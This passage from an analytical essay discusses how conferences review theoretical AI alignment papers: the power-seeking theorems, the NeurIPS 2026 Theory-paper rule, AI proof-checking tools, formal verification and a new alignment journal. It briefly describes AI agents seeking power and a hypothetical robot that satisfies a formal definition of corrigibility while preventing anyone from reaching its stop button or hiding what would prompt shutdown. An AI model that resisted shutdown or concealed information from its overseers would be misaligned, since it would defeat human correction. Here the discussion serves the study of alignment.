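Turner's blog post also uses an analogy to answer the objection that real reward functions are not random. If a sensible person had strong reasons to think that typing random strings usually makes a computer explode, they would not start typing a thesis on it just because a thesis is not random. They would first find out what causes the explosions. This is a good argument for caution and further research, but it includes no estimate of how likely the thesis is to cause an explosion.

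A sequel at NeurIPS 2022, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumptions that agents act optimally and see the whole state, both of which the first paper had listed as limits. It requires only that a decision procedure be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Suppose an agent in the candy game picks its favourite final state 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. It waits 20% of the time if its favourite is candy and 90% of the time if its favourite is chocolate or the hug, so waiting is still the more likely choice for two of the three possible favourites. An agent that always takes candy, whatever its settings, is not retargetable.

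The sequel addresses the complaint that trained systems are rarely optimal, but the objection about counting still applies. The first paper counted reward functions and the sequel counts parameter settings, some of which training may make far more likely than others.

In May 2023, Turner added a note to the blog post, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment." His main reason was that it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in reinforcement learning. Rewards adjust a system during training, but the trained system need not aim to maximise reward. An optimal policy for a reward function may therefore be a poor guide to what training on that function produces. Turner wrote that the sequel treats reward functions more realistically.

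### A wrong proof and a theorem that readers stretch

A wrong proof and an overinterpreted theorem call for different remedies. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give examples of both from machine learning. One is the widely used formula log n − (n − 1)/n for how far a language model's output shifts, measured by KL divergence, when someone generates n answers and keeps the best. The formula was supposed to be exact, but it is really an upper bound. One counterexample is enough to show that it isn't exact. If a model can give only one answer, the shift is zero, but the formula gives about 0.19 for n = 2.

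Another example is a group of papers predicting that AI models will deteriorate as they train on the output of earlier models. The papers assumed that each new model trains only on its predecessor's output. In later experiments that kept the original data in the training set, the models deteriorated little or not at all. The original reasoning was valid, but its assumption did not match the situation people cared about.

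The power-seeking theorem is closer to the second example. No change to Appendix E would answer Thorstad's objection, and a proof checker could approve every line without detecting the problem. The remedy is to state more clearly which environments the theorem covers and what "most" means, then look for separate evidence about how AI systems acquire goals. By contrast, the faulty exploration schedule in the 2017 paper on interruptions was a mathematical error that changing an exponent could have fixed.

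A reviewer can do part of this work by comparing the abstract with the theorem. Finding the one-way street example requires no knowledge of the appendix, and the example shows that "seek power" needs a careful definition. The random ghost example is harder to find because the reader has to understand the exact symmetry condition, and few reviewers could spend 40 hours on one paper.

### Should conferences publish refutations?

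Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences such as NeurIPS create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with its own review criteria, for papers that challenge earlier ones. Conferences would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticises. The original authors could take part in the review, and researchers could submit critiques of their own work. The track would explicitly cover results that are technically correct but misleadingly interpreted.

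The proposal argues that conferences, unlike journals, usually have no editors who can attach a correction to a published paper or retract it. Critics therefore turn to blogs and social media, where no independent expert checks their claims and readers may never find them. The proposal acknowledges that much of its evidence is anecdotal. It reports that a published critique of a well-known paper received 2% as many citations as the original. This may reflect poor visibility, but researchers also tend to cite a result more often than a criticism of it.

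The power-seeking dispute gives the proposal some support. Turner's 2023 note is at the top of a blog post, and the abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings does not link to it. Someone who finds only the conference paper will not learn that Turner, its first author, came to see closely related results as practically irrelevant. A short, linked critique would fix this and give some academic credit to a reader who spends 40 hours on someone else's theorem.

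But the criticism appeared on the forum before NeurIPS accepted the paper. The author answered it in detail, and at least one disputed sentence changed. A conference track that opened once a year would have been too slow to improve the paper before publication.

The proposal also considers three objections: that main tracks already accept important critiques, that a special track would attract hostile or petty submissions, and that critiques can themselves be wrong. It answers them with strict criteria and a right of reply. These should work well for errors like the KL formula, where reviewers can check a counterexample, but less well for Thorstad's argument, because reviewers who disagree about how training shapes goals will probably also disagree about whether the criticism succeeds. The track could still publish such an argument alongside the authors' reply, without treating acceptance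 as a ruling on who is right.

NeurIPS has added specialised tracks before, including one for datasets and benchmarks. A pilot track for position papers received nearly 700 submissions, considered 496 after withdrawals and early rejections, and accepted 40, about 8% of those considered (NeurIPS, 2025). If a refutations track were as selective, most critiques would still end up on blogs. An easier first step would be to let authors and critics attach short, reviewed notes to published papers. This would suit a case like this one, where the proof is correct and readers mainly need to know how widely the result applies.

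## The NeurIPS 2026 rule that theory papers need no experiments

Since 2026, NeurIPS has told reviewers that a paper submitted under the contribution type Theory "shouldn't be penalized for lacking experiments". The rule applies only to papers of that type. NeurIPS had no rule discouraging requests for experiments in 2016, 2017 and 2018, when reviewers made them of papers whose main results were theorems.

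### The five contribution types

Authors choose one type when they submit a paper to the main track. In a blog post introducing the types, NeurIPS (2026) said they are meant to support the variety of papers that belong at the conference.

| Type | Main contribution | What reviewers should look for |
|---|---|---|
| General | Anything that fits no other type | Claims with support from theory or experiments |
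| Theory | Theoretical analyses and proofs | Correct results; experiments are optional |
| Use-Inspired | An approach to a specific real-world need | A need that people outside NeurIPS already had |
| Concept & Feasibility | A very new idea, too large to validate in one paper | Strong support for the claims, and exceptional novelty and promise |
| Negative Results | Understanding a negative result | A surprising result that changes how people see an important question |

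NeurIPS expects most papers to use the General type. All five types share the same review form and differ only in how reviewers interpret the criteria. Nobody can change a paper's type after submission, and the conference rejects duplicates submitted under different types without reviewing them.

NeurIPS's descriptions for authors and reviewers do not always agree. The author handbook describes a Concept & Feasibility paper as a high-risk idea with "preliminary results". The reviewer guidelines require strong support for the claims and contrast these papers with workshop papers, whose ideas may be only partly supported. An alignment researcher with a promising definition and an incomplete proof might choose this type because of the handbook, then face reviewers who expect more.

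### What the Theory guidelines ask for

Correctness comes first. Reviewers need not verify every line of a proof, but they should examine the core arguments closely enough to be highly confident in the results. They also need not read the appendix, though a reviewer who skips it can't be highly confident in a theorem whose main argument is there.

Authors can avoid the conflict by putting the central step in the main text. In the 2021 power-seeking paper, that step takes only a few sentences to explain. But a reviewer could follow the new instruction carefully and still miss the mistake in the 2017 paper on interruptions, because the later theorems did not depend on it.

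The guidance on assumptions is vaguer. The standard for a good assumption varies with the kind of contribution, and reviewers should weigh assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature. In an established field, a reviewer can look up what earlier papers assumed. A theoretical alignment paper often introduces its own model, so reviewers may have little to compare it with. The 2020 reviewers who disputed whether human utility rises with every attribute could have the same argument today. The reference to novelty may help authors a little, since a reviewer can accept a strong assumption when the result is the first of its kind.

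The guidelines make experiments optional in Theory papers. They also say that a new algorithm need not outperform the best existing methods, and that authors can use any experiments to explore the theory instead of competing on the largest datasets. This protects authors who include a small simulation, such as the grid world in the 2016 paper on cooperative games, because reviewers could otherwise treat the simulation as something extra to criticise.

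Under its clarity criterion, NeurIPS asks for intuition as well as rigour. The relevant sentence is garbled, but it seems to mean that authors should outline the strategy of a proof, or the idea behind a new definition, before the technical details. The disputed proof of Theorem 1 in the 2016 paper needed this kind of explanation. However, explanations take up room in a nine-page text, so authors who add them may have to move more of the proof to the appendix.

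The Theory guidelines do not mention notation, so a reviewer who finds an undefined symbol has to rely on the general test of clarity, which is whether an expert could reproduce the result. Authors must also make clear early what kind of theoretical contribution they offer and which parts are new. The 2018 paper on inferring preferences had trouble showing which parts were new, because a reviewer recognised its first theorem from earlier work.

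The guidelines on significance and originality may help alignment papers as much as the sentence about experiments. A paper can be significant because it introduces a rigorous framework or definition that gives researchers a vocabulary for a new problem, or because it makes progress on a problem the community already studies. It can be original because it uses a new proof technique, combines tools from other disciplines, or defines a problem in a new way. Two of the 2016 reviewers found the theorems straightforward or not very deep, and a 2020 reviewer called the main result obvious. Under the new guidelines, a paper with an easy proof can still be original if its framework is new.

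### What the rules already allowed

NeurIPS allowed purely theoretical papers before 2026, since a proof counted as support for a claim. But in 2025 it did not tell reviewers how to treat a paper with no experiments, so a reviewer could accept the proof and still count the missing experiments as a weakness.

ICML and ICLR are still in roughly that position. The table compares their 2026 instructions with those of NeurIPS.

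| Conference | Missing experiments | Requests for more experiments |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | No specific instruction | No specific instruction |
| NeurIPS 2026 | No penalty for Theory papers | The reviewer should explain what question the experiment would answer |
| ICML 2026 | No specific instruction | No specific instruction |
| ICLR 2026 | No specific instruction | Allowed if limited in scope and meant to validate existing results |

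To judge soundness, ICML asks reviewers to check the proofs and assumptions if a paper includes theoretical results, and the design of the experiments if it includes empirical results. Read literally, the second question doesn't apply to a paper with no experiments. ICML also tells reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact, so a reviewer who finds a correct theorem unimportant should still give it a good soundness score. But on the overall scale, ICML uses "limited evaluation" as an example of a weakness and expects "strong evaluation" for the top grade.

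ICLR's reviewer guide recognises a new theoretical finding as a legitimate objective and notes that different objectives call for different considerations, but it doesn't specify them for theory. Its list of possible strengths includes being "experimentally rigorous", and it tells reviewers to count a paper as weak if it falls short on any item. A careful reviewer would ignore experimental rigour when judging a paper of theorems, but the guide doesn't include that instruction.

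The guide also includes two sample reviews. The favourable one is about a reinforcement learning method with both theory and experiments. The reviewer questions a step in a proof on page 18, presumably in the appendix, and requests several more experiments. In the unfavourable one, the reviewer objects that neither theory nor practice justifies the algorithm, and asks for "a proof or any kind of evidence" that the approach is sound. Both reviewers take proofs seriously, but ICLR gives no sample review of a paper that contains only proofs, which is the example a newcomer would need most.

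NeurIPS also now requires reviewers to explain any experiment they propose, whatever the type of paper. This rule could have been quite effective against the 2018 demand for human data. If asked what question the data would answer, the reviewer could not have named Theorem 1 and would have had to rely on the better objection, about whether existing methods fail in practice. NeurIPS also reminds reviewers that authors may lack the computing resources to run large experiments during the short rebuttal period.

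Two smaller wording changes help theoretical alignment papers of any type. The general originality criterion in 2025 mentioned new tasks and methods, and the 2026 version adds "problem framings" and metrics. For an overall score of 5 (Accept), a paper previously needed high impact on at least one area of AI, or moderate to high impact on several. The first option now requires only "high potential value", which a theorem about AI systems that don't exist yet can have more easily than impact.

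### How the earlier papers would fit

NeurIPS accepted the papers in the earlier sections before the types existed, so classifying those papers takes judgment. The example papers in the NeurIPS blog post are a better guide than the one-line definitions. One of them, a 2018 paper on the mathematics of very wide neural networks, includes some illustrative experiments, but NeurIPS classifies it as Theory because it focuses on proofs.

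| Paper | Best fit | Another possibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (2016) | Theory | General | A framework and theorems, with simulations to illustrate them |
| Dynamic safe interruptibility (2017) | Theory | None | A definition and proofs, with no experiments |
| Inferring preferences from behaviour (2018) | Negative Results | Theory | An argument that a widely trusted approach cannot work |
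| Incomplete objectives (2020) | Theory | Negative Results | A proof of harm, together with remedies |
| Power-seeking (2021) | Theory | None | A definition of power and a theorem about optimal policies |

The 2018 paper is the hardest to classify. NeurIPS's closest example is a 2017 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved that a risk score cannot generally satisfy several reasonable definitions of fairness at once. NeurIPS lists that paper under Negative Results, although it relies heavily on theory and does not use experiments to show its result. By analogy, the 2018 paper belongs there too, because it proves that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want.

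Authors who chose Negative Results would have to meet a higher standard. The result must contradict something many people believe and matter enough to change how the community approaches a question. NeurIPS gives the example that a linear classifier cannot separate a nonlinear boundary, which falls short because it surprises nobody, even though it is provable, clear and important.

One of the 2018 reviewers thought researchers already knew that behaviour leaves the reward function ambiguous, and might have grouped Theorem 1, which has a one-line proof, with the linear classifier. The paper's argument about simplicity is more surprising, but it depends on a conjecture. NeurIPS allows authors to support a negative result with rigorous proofs, with conjectures and "careful experimentation", or with a combination, so a reviewer could reasonably ask for experiments to support the conjecture.

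Choosing Theory would have given the authors a better answer to the complaint about missing human participants, but choosing Negative Results would have given them a better answer to the same reviewer's complaint that the paper offered few solutions. NeurIPS does not require negative results papers to suggest a way around the problem, and the Theory guidelines include no similar assurance. Before seeing any reviews, the authors would have had to decide which complaint worried them more.

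The choice is easier for the 2020 paper, although its theorem about unlimited harm sounds like a negative result. The area chair praised the paper for making accepted ideas precise. That can be a significant contribution under Theory, but it would be a poor argument that the result is surprising.

A paper whose main contribution is a definition may not belong in the main track. Another of NeurIPS's examples is *Fairness Through Awareness*, in which Dwork and colleagues define what it means for an algorithm to treat similar people similarly. NeurIPS acknowledges that they could have considered General or Theory, but recommends the Evaluations & Datasets Track because the main contribution is a new fairness metric.

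This fits awkwardly with the Theory guidelines, which count new definitions as a form of significance. The difference seems to be whether the definition is mainly a way to measure something. The power-seeking paper defines a measure of power but uses it to prove theorems, so Theory is the better fit. A paper that defined a measure of how catastrophic an AI system's behaviour was, but proved little about it, would be closer to the fairness example. Its authors could not count on the sentence about experiments, because the Evaluations & Datasets Track has its own review form.

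### Papers that mix theorems with other claims

Suppose a paper proves when an overseer can detect that an AI system is deceiving it, then trains a detector and tests it on language models. If the authors choose Theory, reviewers should not expect the detector to beat existing ones. A reviewer who thinks the detector is the main contribution and the theorem adds little cannot move the paper to General and has to judge it as a Theory paper. NeurIPS does not explain how to review a paper when the authors' choice seems wrong.

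If authors choose General, a proof still counts as support for a claim, but reviewers have no instruction to overlook weak experiments. General is the default, and authors who are unsure will probably choose it. Papers that combine theory and experiments may therefore have the least protection, even though they best connect theorems to real systems.

Even a pure Theory paper can include claims that need evidence. A theorem about optimal policies needs no experiment, but the claim that trained language models behave like optimal policies is empirical, and a reviewer can ask for evidence of it without breaking the rule. Much of the dispute over the power-seeking paper was about how far the first kind of claim supports the second. Authors can avoid a request for experiments by claiming only what they prove, though the paper may then seem less important.

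### Reviewers who ignore the guidance

Reviewers must select the paper's type on the form to confirm that they have read the guidelines for it, but this doesn't prove that they have. NeurIPS notes next to each of the four criteria that the definition depends on the contribution type. The overall score has no such note, and its descriptions still list "limited evaluation" as a reason to reject. A reviewer could therefore give a proof 4 out of 4 for quality and still mark the paper as a borderline reject because it has no experiments.

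One reviewer who disregards the guidance can matter. If each of a paper's four reviewers independently had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The 10% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rate.

Much therefore depends on the area chair. NeurIPS asks area chairs to consider whether reviewers are adapting fairly to the contribution type, and reminds them that not all papers require extensive computational experiments. It also warns that reviewers often treat unfashionable subjects unfairly. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes a pilot in which area chairs can act early, because they write an initial meta-review before the authors respond.

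This meta-review lists the questions that could change the decision. NeurIPS says it should include problems such as an incorrect proof that undermines the main theorem, and that authors can ignore others, such as unreasonable requests for additional experiments. If the authors answer all the listed questions successfully, the area chair should be ready to accept the paper. An area chair who disagrees with a reviewer's demand for experiments can therefore tell the authors not to address it in their rebuttal.

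An area chair who shares the reviewer's view is unlikely to do this. In 2026 NeurIPS tried to give each area chair papers from a single subject area to make decisions more consistent, but papers in the same subject area can still have different contribution types. An area chair who handles mostly empirical safety papers may judge a lone theoretical paper against them, while an area chair in learning theory may know the mathematics well but care little about alignment.

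The conference can also penalise reviewers, in extreme cases by rejecting their own submissions. It reserves this for gross negligence, such as placeholder reviews that the reviewer refuses to fix. A thoughtful review with one request for experiments would be very unlikely to qualify.

### The same objection under another name

A reviewer who dislikes papers without experiments can follow the rule and still recommend rejection. The reviewer can call the paper's relevance to real systems unclear and score it low for significance, without mentioning the missing experiments. The guidelines list ways a Theory paper can be significant, but reviewers still decide whether a phenomenon is interesting or a problem is important.

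This judgment is sometimes fair. The 2020 reviewers' doubts about whether the model fitted existing AI systems were worth raising, and an experiment on a real website might have answered some of them. Under Theory, a reviewer with the same concern has a weak case for requesting that experiment but can reasonably say that the assumption seems unrealistic.

Authors may find it harder to answer a reviewer who considers their topic insignificant than one who asks for a simulation. They can run a simulation, and NeurIPS lets them report new results in a rebuttal, although it still bases the decision on the original submission. It is less clear what would satisfy a reviewer who objects to the topic. The rule could therefore make some reviews less specific without making them more favourable.

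### Early evidence from the 2026 conference

NeurIPS does not appear to have published submission or acceptance figures by contribution type, so nobody outside the conference can say whether Theory papers did better than before. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, count 7,896 papers in the main track, about 49% more than in 2025. This total is little help, because the number of Theory papers could have grown by half while their share stayed the same.

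Papers of proofs could win the conference's top awards. In December, NeurIPS (2026) announced four best papers and two runners-up in the main track. Judging by the conference's summaries, one of the best papers and both runners-up consist mainly of theory. The winning theory paper settles a question from the 1990s about how precisely an algorithm can learn certain functions from examples. The announcement does not give the papers' contribution types, which are hard to guess. For example, one runner-up proves that a prediction method keeps its guarantee if it uses a fixed number of bits more than the shortest description, but can lose it if the excess is a fixed percentage. That result could count as Theory or as a negative result.

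None of the six papers is about alignment. The three theory papers study established questions in learning theory, where reviewers can compare assumptions with those in a large literature. Their success is little evidence of how reviewers treat a paper when they must first be persuaded to accept its new model. The selection also started from about 85 candidates, roughly 70 of which had high reviewer scores, so it provides no evidence about papers near the borderline, where a demand for experiments would most reduce the chance of acceptance.

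Researchers could test the rule's effect more directly with the scores for individual criteria, which use the same four-point scales in 2025 and 2026. They would first have to identify the 2025 papers that would have counted as Theory. If reviewers stopped lowering quality scores for missing experiments, Theory papers' quality scores should have risen between the two years relative to other papers'. If reviewers only moved the objection to significance, Theory papers' significance scores should have fallen by a similar amount. Public reviews cover too few rejected papers for this comparison, but the program chairs have the complete data and could do it themselves.

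## Checking proofs with AI tools

In 2025 and 2026, several conferences tried AI tools that can read a whole paper, including the appendix, which reviewers may skip. These tools find many mathematical errors that people miss, but they also report errors that do not exist.

### Why appendix proofs go unchecked

Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that a reviewer can need days to check a dense proof line by line. The cost estimate for ICLR mentioned earlier allows three hours for a whole review. The 2021 power-seeking paper has 32 pages of appendices, so a reviewer who spent all three hours on them would have less than six minutes per page. Jayaram and colleagues write that reviewers rarely check a submission's proofs in full, even at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical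 computer science.

Few people are qualified to do this work for a theoretical alignment paper, because it requires both following the mathematics and knowing the alignment problem. The number of papers is growing much faster than the number of people qualified to check them. ICLR received 11,672 submissions for 2025 and 19,809 for 2026, and STOC's organisers put the figure for 2027 at about 60,000.

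Reviewers also have little incentive to check proofs. A reviewer who spends two days on an appendix and finds no errors will write much the same review as one who skipped it.

### An AI review for every paper at AAAI

AAAI, a large general AI conference, ran the biggest trial in autumn 2025. All 22,977 papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review included no score or recommendation and did not replace a human reviewer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which used OpenAI's GPT-5 to examine each paper in five stages. In one stage it checked equations, proofs and algorithms, and could run Python code. The model then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

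In early tests, the model misread mathematical notation in PDF files. The organisers therefore also gave it a text version with the formulas written out as code, but it still misread some notation. The input was the submitted paper, so the system probably did not check proofs that authors uploaded as a separate file.

The organisers received 5,834 voluntary survey responses from authors, reviewers and area chairs. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, but they also thought AI reviews were somewhat more likely to contain such errors. Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6% said the AI had raised a concern that a person would have struggled to find, and 49.4% said it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their view of the paper. In written comments, respondents most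 often complained that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly.

Survey answers cannot show whether the reported errors were real, so Biswas and colleagues also used a model to insert errors into 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 76% of the 144 errors in correctness, compared with 61% for a single prompt, but only 45% of the 154 errors concerning significance. These rates do not measure false alarms.

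### An assistant for authors

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) gives authors feedback before they submit. It divides a paper into segments, uses more computation on the harder ones, checks each in the context of the whole paper, and combines the findings into one report. STOC offered PAT to authors in November 2025 and ICML in January 2026. NeurIPS (2026) and ICLR have since offered it too. In the STOC and ICML trials, reviewers did not see the reports.

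Of the 124 STOC authors who answered a survey, 11.6% said PAT had found a significant problem in their theory, one that took over an hour to fix. At ICML, 35.4% of respondents whose papers contained theory said the same. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that ICML papers may be less rigorous. That is plausible, but the two conferences used different versions of PAT. Responding was also voluntary, and authors whose theorems PAT had helped fix had more reason than most to respond. ICML received 869 responses after PAT had processed about 4,500 papers.

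The published results are also inconsistent. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) reports that 73.3% of ICML respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, while the later paper on PAT gives 90.7%.

PAT also makes mistakes. Only 55.8% of STOC respondents and 64.8% of ICML respondents said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. It sometimes declares a correct proof wrong. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that PAT has trouble with complex notation. STOC's organisers warned in the terms of the trial, *Experimental Program*, that the model might flag steps that rely on well-known results the paper does not state.

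Authors can often dismiss a false alarm quickly because they know the proof. A reviewer who does not know the proof might copy the false alarm into a review, where it would look much like the mistaken objection to the 2017 lemma on interruptions. Authors are also in the best position to fix notation. PAT often found symbols with two meanings, reversed inequalities and missing absolute value signs. These errors take minutes to correct before submission, but a reviewer who finds them can come to trust the paper less.

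### How many errors do models find?

Error detection has improved quickly. In a talk included in NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), Nihar Shah described three versions of a paper, each with one major error planted in a key claim. GPT-4 consistently found one of the errors, sometimes found another when prompted towards it, and never found the third.

Jayaram and colleagues tested newer models on 29 real errors in equations and proofs from 26 mathematics and computer science papers. The errors had led to corrections or retractions. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16, while PAT found 26 using the same model. In one case, PAT constructed a counterexample to a false claim that the single call had accepted.

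The rate of false alarms matters just as much. In an illustration from the same paper, each run of a model lists ten possible problems and has a 10% chance of finding the critical error. After ten runs, someone has to check about 100 claims to find one real error. False alarms are also hard to count. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which tests models on mathematics papers with known corrections, treats its false alarm counts as upper bounds, because some of the alarms may be real errors that the author never acknowledged.

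The test closest to theory papers at machine learning conferences is a small one in *SnapJudge* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol graded 17 proofs in which ICLR 2026 reviewers had pointed out a flaw and 13 that reviewers had called correct. In pairs with one proof from each group, the flawed proof got the worse grade 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers' mistakes may explain some of the remaining 19%.

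Different AI systems often miss different errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and together the systems found 93. The seven that none of them found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

Repeating a check with similar tools can give false confidence. *On The Manin Constant* (2026) reports that twelve AI checks with two recent models found no mistake in a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that the OSVerify system then found an error and suggested fixes, although it used an older model. In OSVerify, one agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real. Liu helped develop the system, so the comparison is not neutral, but it suggests that how a check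 is organised can matter more than how recent the model is.

### What reviewers may ask a model

*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes the two policies that the conference let authors and reviewers choose between. Policy A bans the use of language models in reviewing. Policy B lets reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish the text of a review, as long as the service does not train on the submission. Reviewers may not ask a model for strengths, weaknesses or key points, or have it write the review.

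Authors can require Policy A, but any of them who review for ICML must then be willing to follow it too. In a survey answered by 74 past reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred to review under Policy A and 30% under Policy B. About half would require Policy A for their own papers.

Under Policy B, a reviewer may ask a model to explain how line 3 of a proof follows from line 2. Asking whether the proof is correct seems to count as asking for weaknesses, which the policy forbids. The difference is small in practice, since a model's failure to explain a step will often reveal the error. But a conscientious reviewer may avoid asking whether the proof is correct, which is the more useful question, and under Policy A reviewers can't ask either question.

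AI tools can also check the reviews themselves. At ICLR 2025, an AI system privately suggested improvements to more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, for example where a comment was vague. About 27% of reviewers who received suggestions edited their reviews, roughly 17 percentage points more than those who received none. Acceptance rates did not change significantly. A similar tool could prompt a reviewer who calls a proof "either wrong or not clear enough" to name the faulty step.

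### What a proof checker certifies

Formal verification gives much stronger evidence that a proof is correct. An author or AI system writes the definitions, theorem and proof in the language of a proof checker such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Lean rejects undefined symbols, and it would not have accepted the faulty exploration schedule in the 2017 paper.

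The kernel cannot tell whether a definition captures what people mean by a word. Alignment researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. A first attempt at a definition in Lean might be this line:

```
def Corrigible (π : State → Action) : Prop := ∀ s, pressed s → π s = shutDown
```

Under one definition, a policy is corrigible if it shuts down in every state where someone has pressed the stop button. A robot could satisfy this definition by shutting down if someone has pressed the button and otherwise stopping anyone from reaching it. Lean would accept a short proof that this robot is corrigible, because the definition covers only states where someone has already pressed the button. The proof would be correct, but the definition was supposed to exclude exactly this kind of robot.

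The author could add that the policy must never block the button, but a robot could meet that condition and still hide whatever would make its owner want to press it. Finding such gaps requires thinking about what people want from a corrigible system, which is not in the code. The definition of "power" in the 2021 paper has a similar problem. It implies that people have the power to win the lottery, and Lean would accept a formal version of it just as easily.

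People can also make errors when translating an ordinary mathematical statement into Lean. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorem statements that people translated by hand and reviewed. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. Liu reports that OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, with about 230,000 lines of Lean, and that critics disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

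AI audits can help check whether a mathematical statement has been translated correctly into formal language, because mathematicians agree on what the original statement means. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that models catch most mismatches but raise many false alarms. "Corrigible" has no agreed meaning to check a translation against, so even a perfect translation would leave open whether the paper's own definition is right.

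Formal verification could still be very useful to reviewers. With a Lean proof, a reviewer could skip the appendix and spend the three hours on the definitions and assumptions, which the formal statement has to make explicit. Lean proofs are also becoming easier to produce. By October 2026, Axiom Math's AI prover had produced accepted Lean proofs of 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems.

### STOC's response to cheap proofs

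AI has also made new proofs much easier to produce. The work on the Manin constant began when Ping Nie, who had never studied number theory, asked two chatbots to prove the conjecture. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. About half were unverified at release, according to Liu, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three for a sign error and revised fourteen. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes, which may be repairable, in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it examined.

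The STOC 2027 program committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that people can now solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them. It expected too many submissions, more mediocre ones, and speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own papers, so it adopted five experimental rules.

| Rule for STOC 2027 | Main reason |
|---|---|
| At most five submissions per author | Leaves the committee time to discuss papers properly |
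| Submissions carry the authors' names | Authors should stand behind their work |
| Submissions are public | Authors submit finished papers, and reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality |
| Authors submit a video explaining the paper | Shows whether they understand it |
| Authors and reviewers may use AI, with disclosure | Helps with research, writing and checking |

The cap did not keep numbers down, probably because few authors wanted to submit more than five papers. STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. ICLR set a looser general limit of 20 papers per author for 2027, but it allows only one from anyone who has never published at a major AI conference.

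The video rule is the more radical change. In STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the organisers ask for a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, whatever the paper's technical merits. This protects the conference from authors who cannot explain their work, but it could also exclude good mathematicians who speak poorly.

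None of the rules requires anyone to read a whole proof. STOC requires proofs complete enough to verify fully, but its call for papers lets the committee decide whether to read past the first twelve pages. Decisions are due in February 2027, so it is too early to judge the results.

### What a proof is worth when proofs are cheap

Reviewers have often treated a difficult proof as a sign of a good paper, as some did in the 2016 and 2020 reviews. This made some sense when a difficult proof took months, because few people would spend that long on a question they did not understand or care about. If a model can find the proof in an afternoon, the difficulty of the proof is much weaker evidence about the author or the question.

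As proofs become easier to produce, reviewers should give more weight to the choice of what to prove. In a theoretical alignment paper, that means examining the definitions and the model. For example, reviewers can ask whether the definition of "corrigible" excludes the robot that guards its button, or whether harming something an objective omits always frees resources. The papers in the earlier sections often had short proofs, and their lasting value, where they had any, came mostly from the framework.

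However, models can also produce definitions easily. Someone could generate a hundred definitions of power, each with a correct theorem, and a proof checker could not tell which definitions were good. Reviewers already disagree more about assumptions than about proofs. If machines verify correctness before review, the remaining decisions will depend more on taste, and committees could become less consistent. The AAAI system's low score on significance suggests that AI reviewers would help less with those decisions.

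Conferences could also end up rewarding what their tools can check. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a blogger named Jessica argues that automated checks become "policy levers" once they are part of reviewing, and draw authors away from work the checks do not reward, such as better theory. Her main concern is checks on empirical methods, but proof checking could have a similar effect within theory. An author who wants a clean report is safer proving a long theorem about a convenient model than proposing a new definition.

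AI tools that produce proofs quickly can also help test assumptions and definitions. A reviewer who doubts an assumption can use a model to check whether the theorem holds without it, as Neth did by hand for the 2020 paper on incomplete objectives. An author who proposes a definition of corrigibility can use a model to search for the worst agent that satisfies it, and describe that agent next to the definition. A reviewer could then judge the definition from that example in minutes, without reading the appendix.

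## A journal and other venues for theoretical alignment work

Large conferences have to find reviewers for thousands of papers at once, and few of those reviewers know both the mathematics and the alignment problem. In 2026, a group of researchers announced the Alignment Journal, which would pay its reviewers and focus initially on theory. In September, the journal named its editors and began inviting selected papers. It planned to open submissions to everyone in October, so by early December the first open submissions would have been in review for only about two months. It is too early to judge the journal by its papers, but some of its rules could change how reviewers treat proofs.

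Two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run the journal, and a senior editorial board of eight makes the scholarly decisions. The board includes Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on cooperative games and the 2020 paper on incomplete objectives, and Benjamin Van Roy, who co-wrote the 2026 paper on catastrophic performance. For each submission, a senior editor usually recruits an action editor, who does much the same job as an area chair.

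### Why the founders wanted a new venue

The founders of the Alignment Journal see problems with every existing option.

| Venue | Strength | Founders' objection |
|---|---|---|
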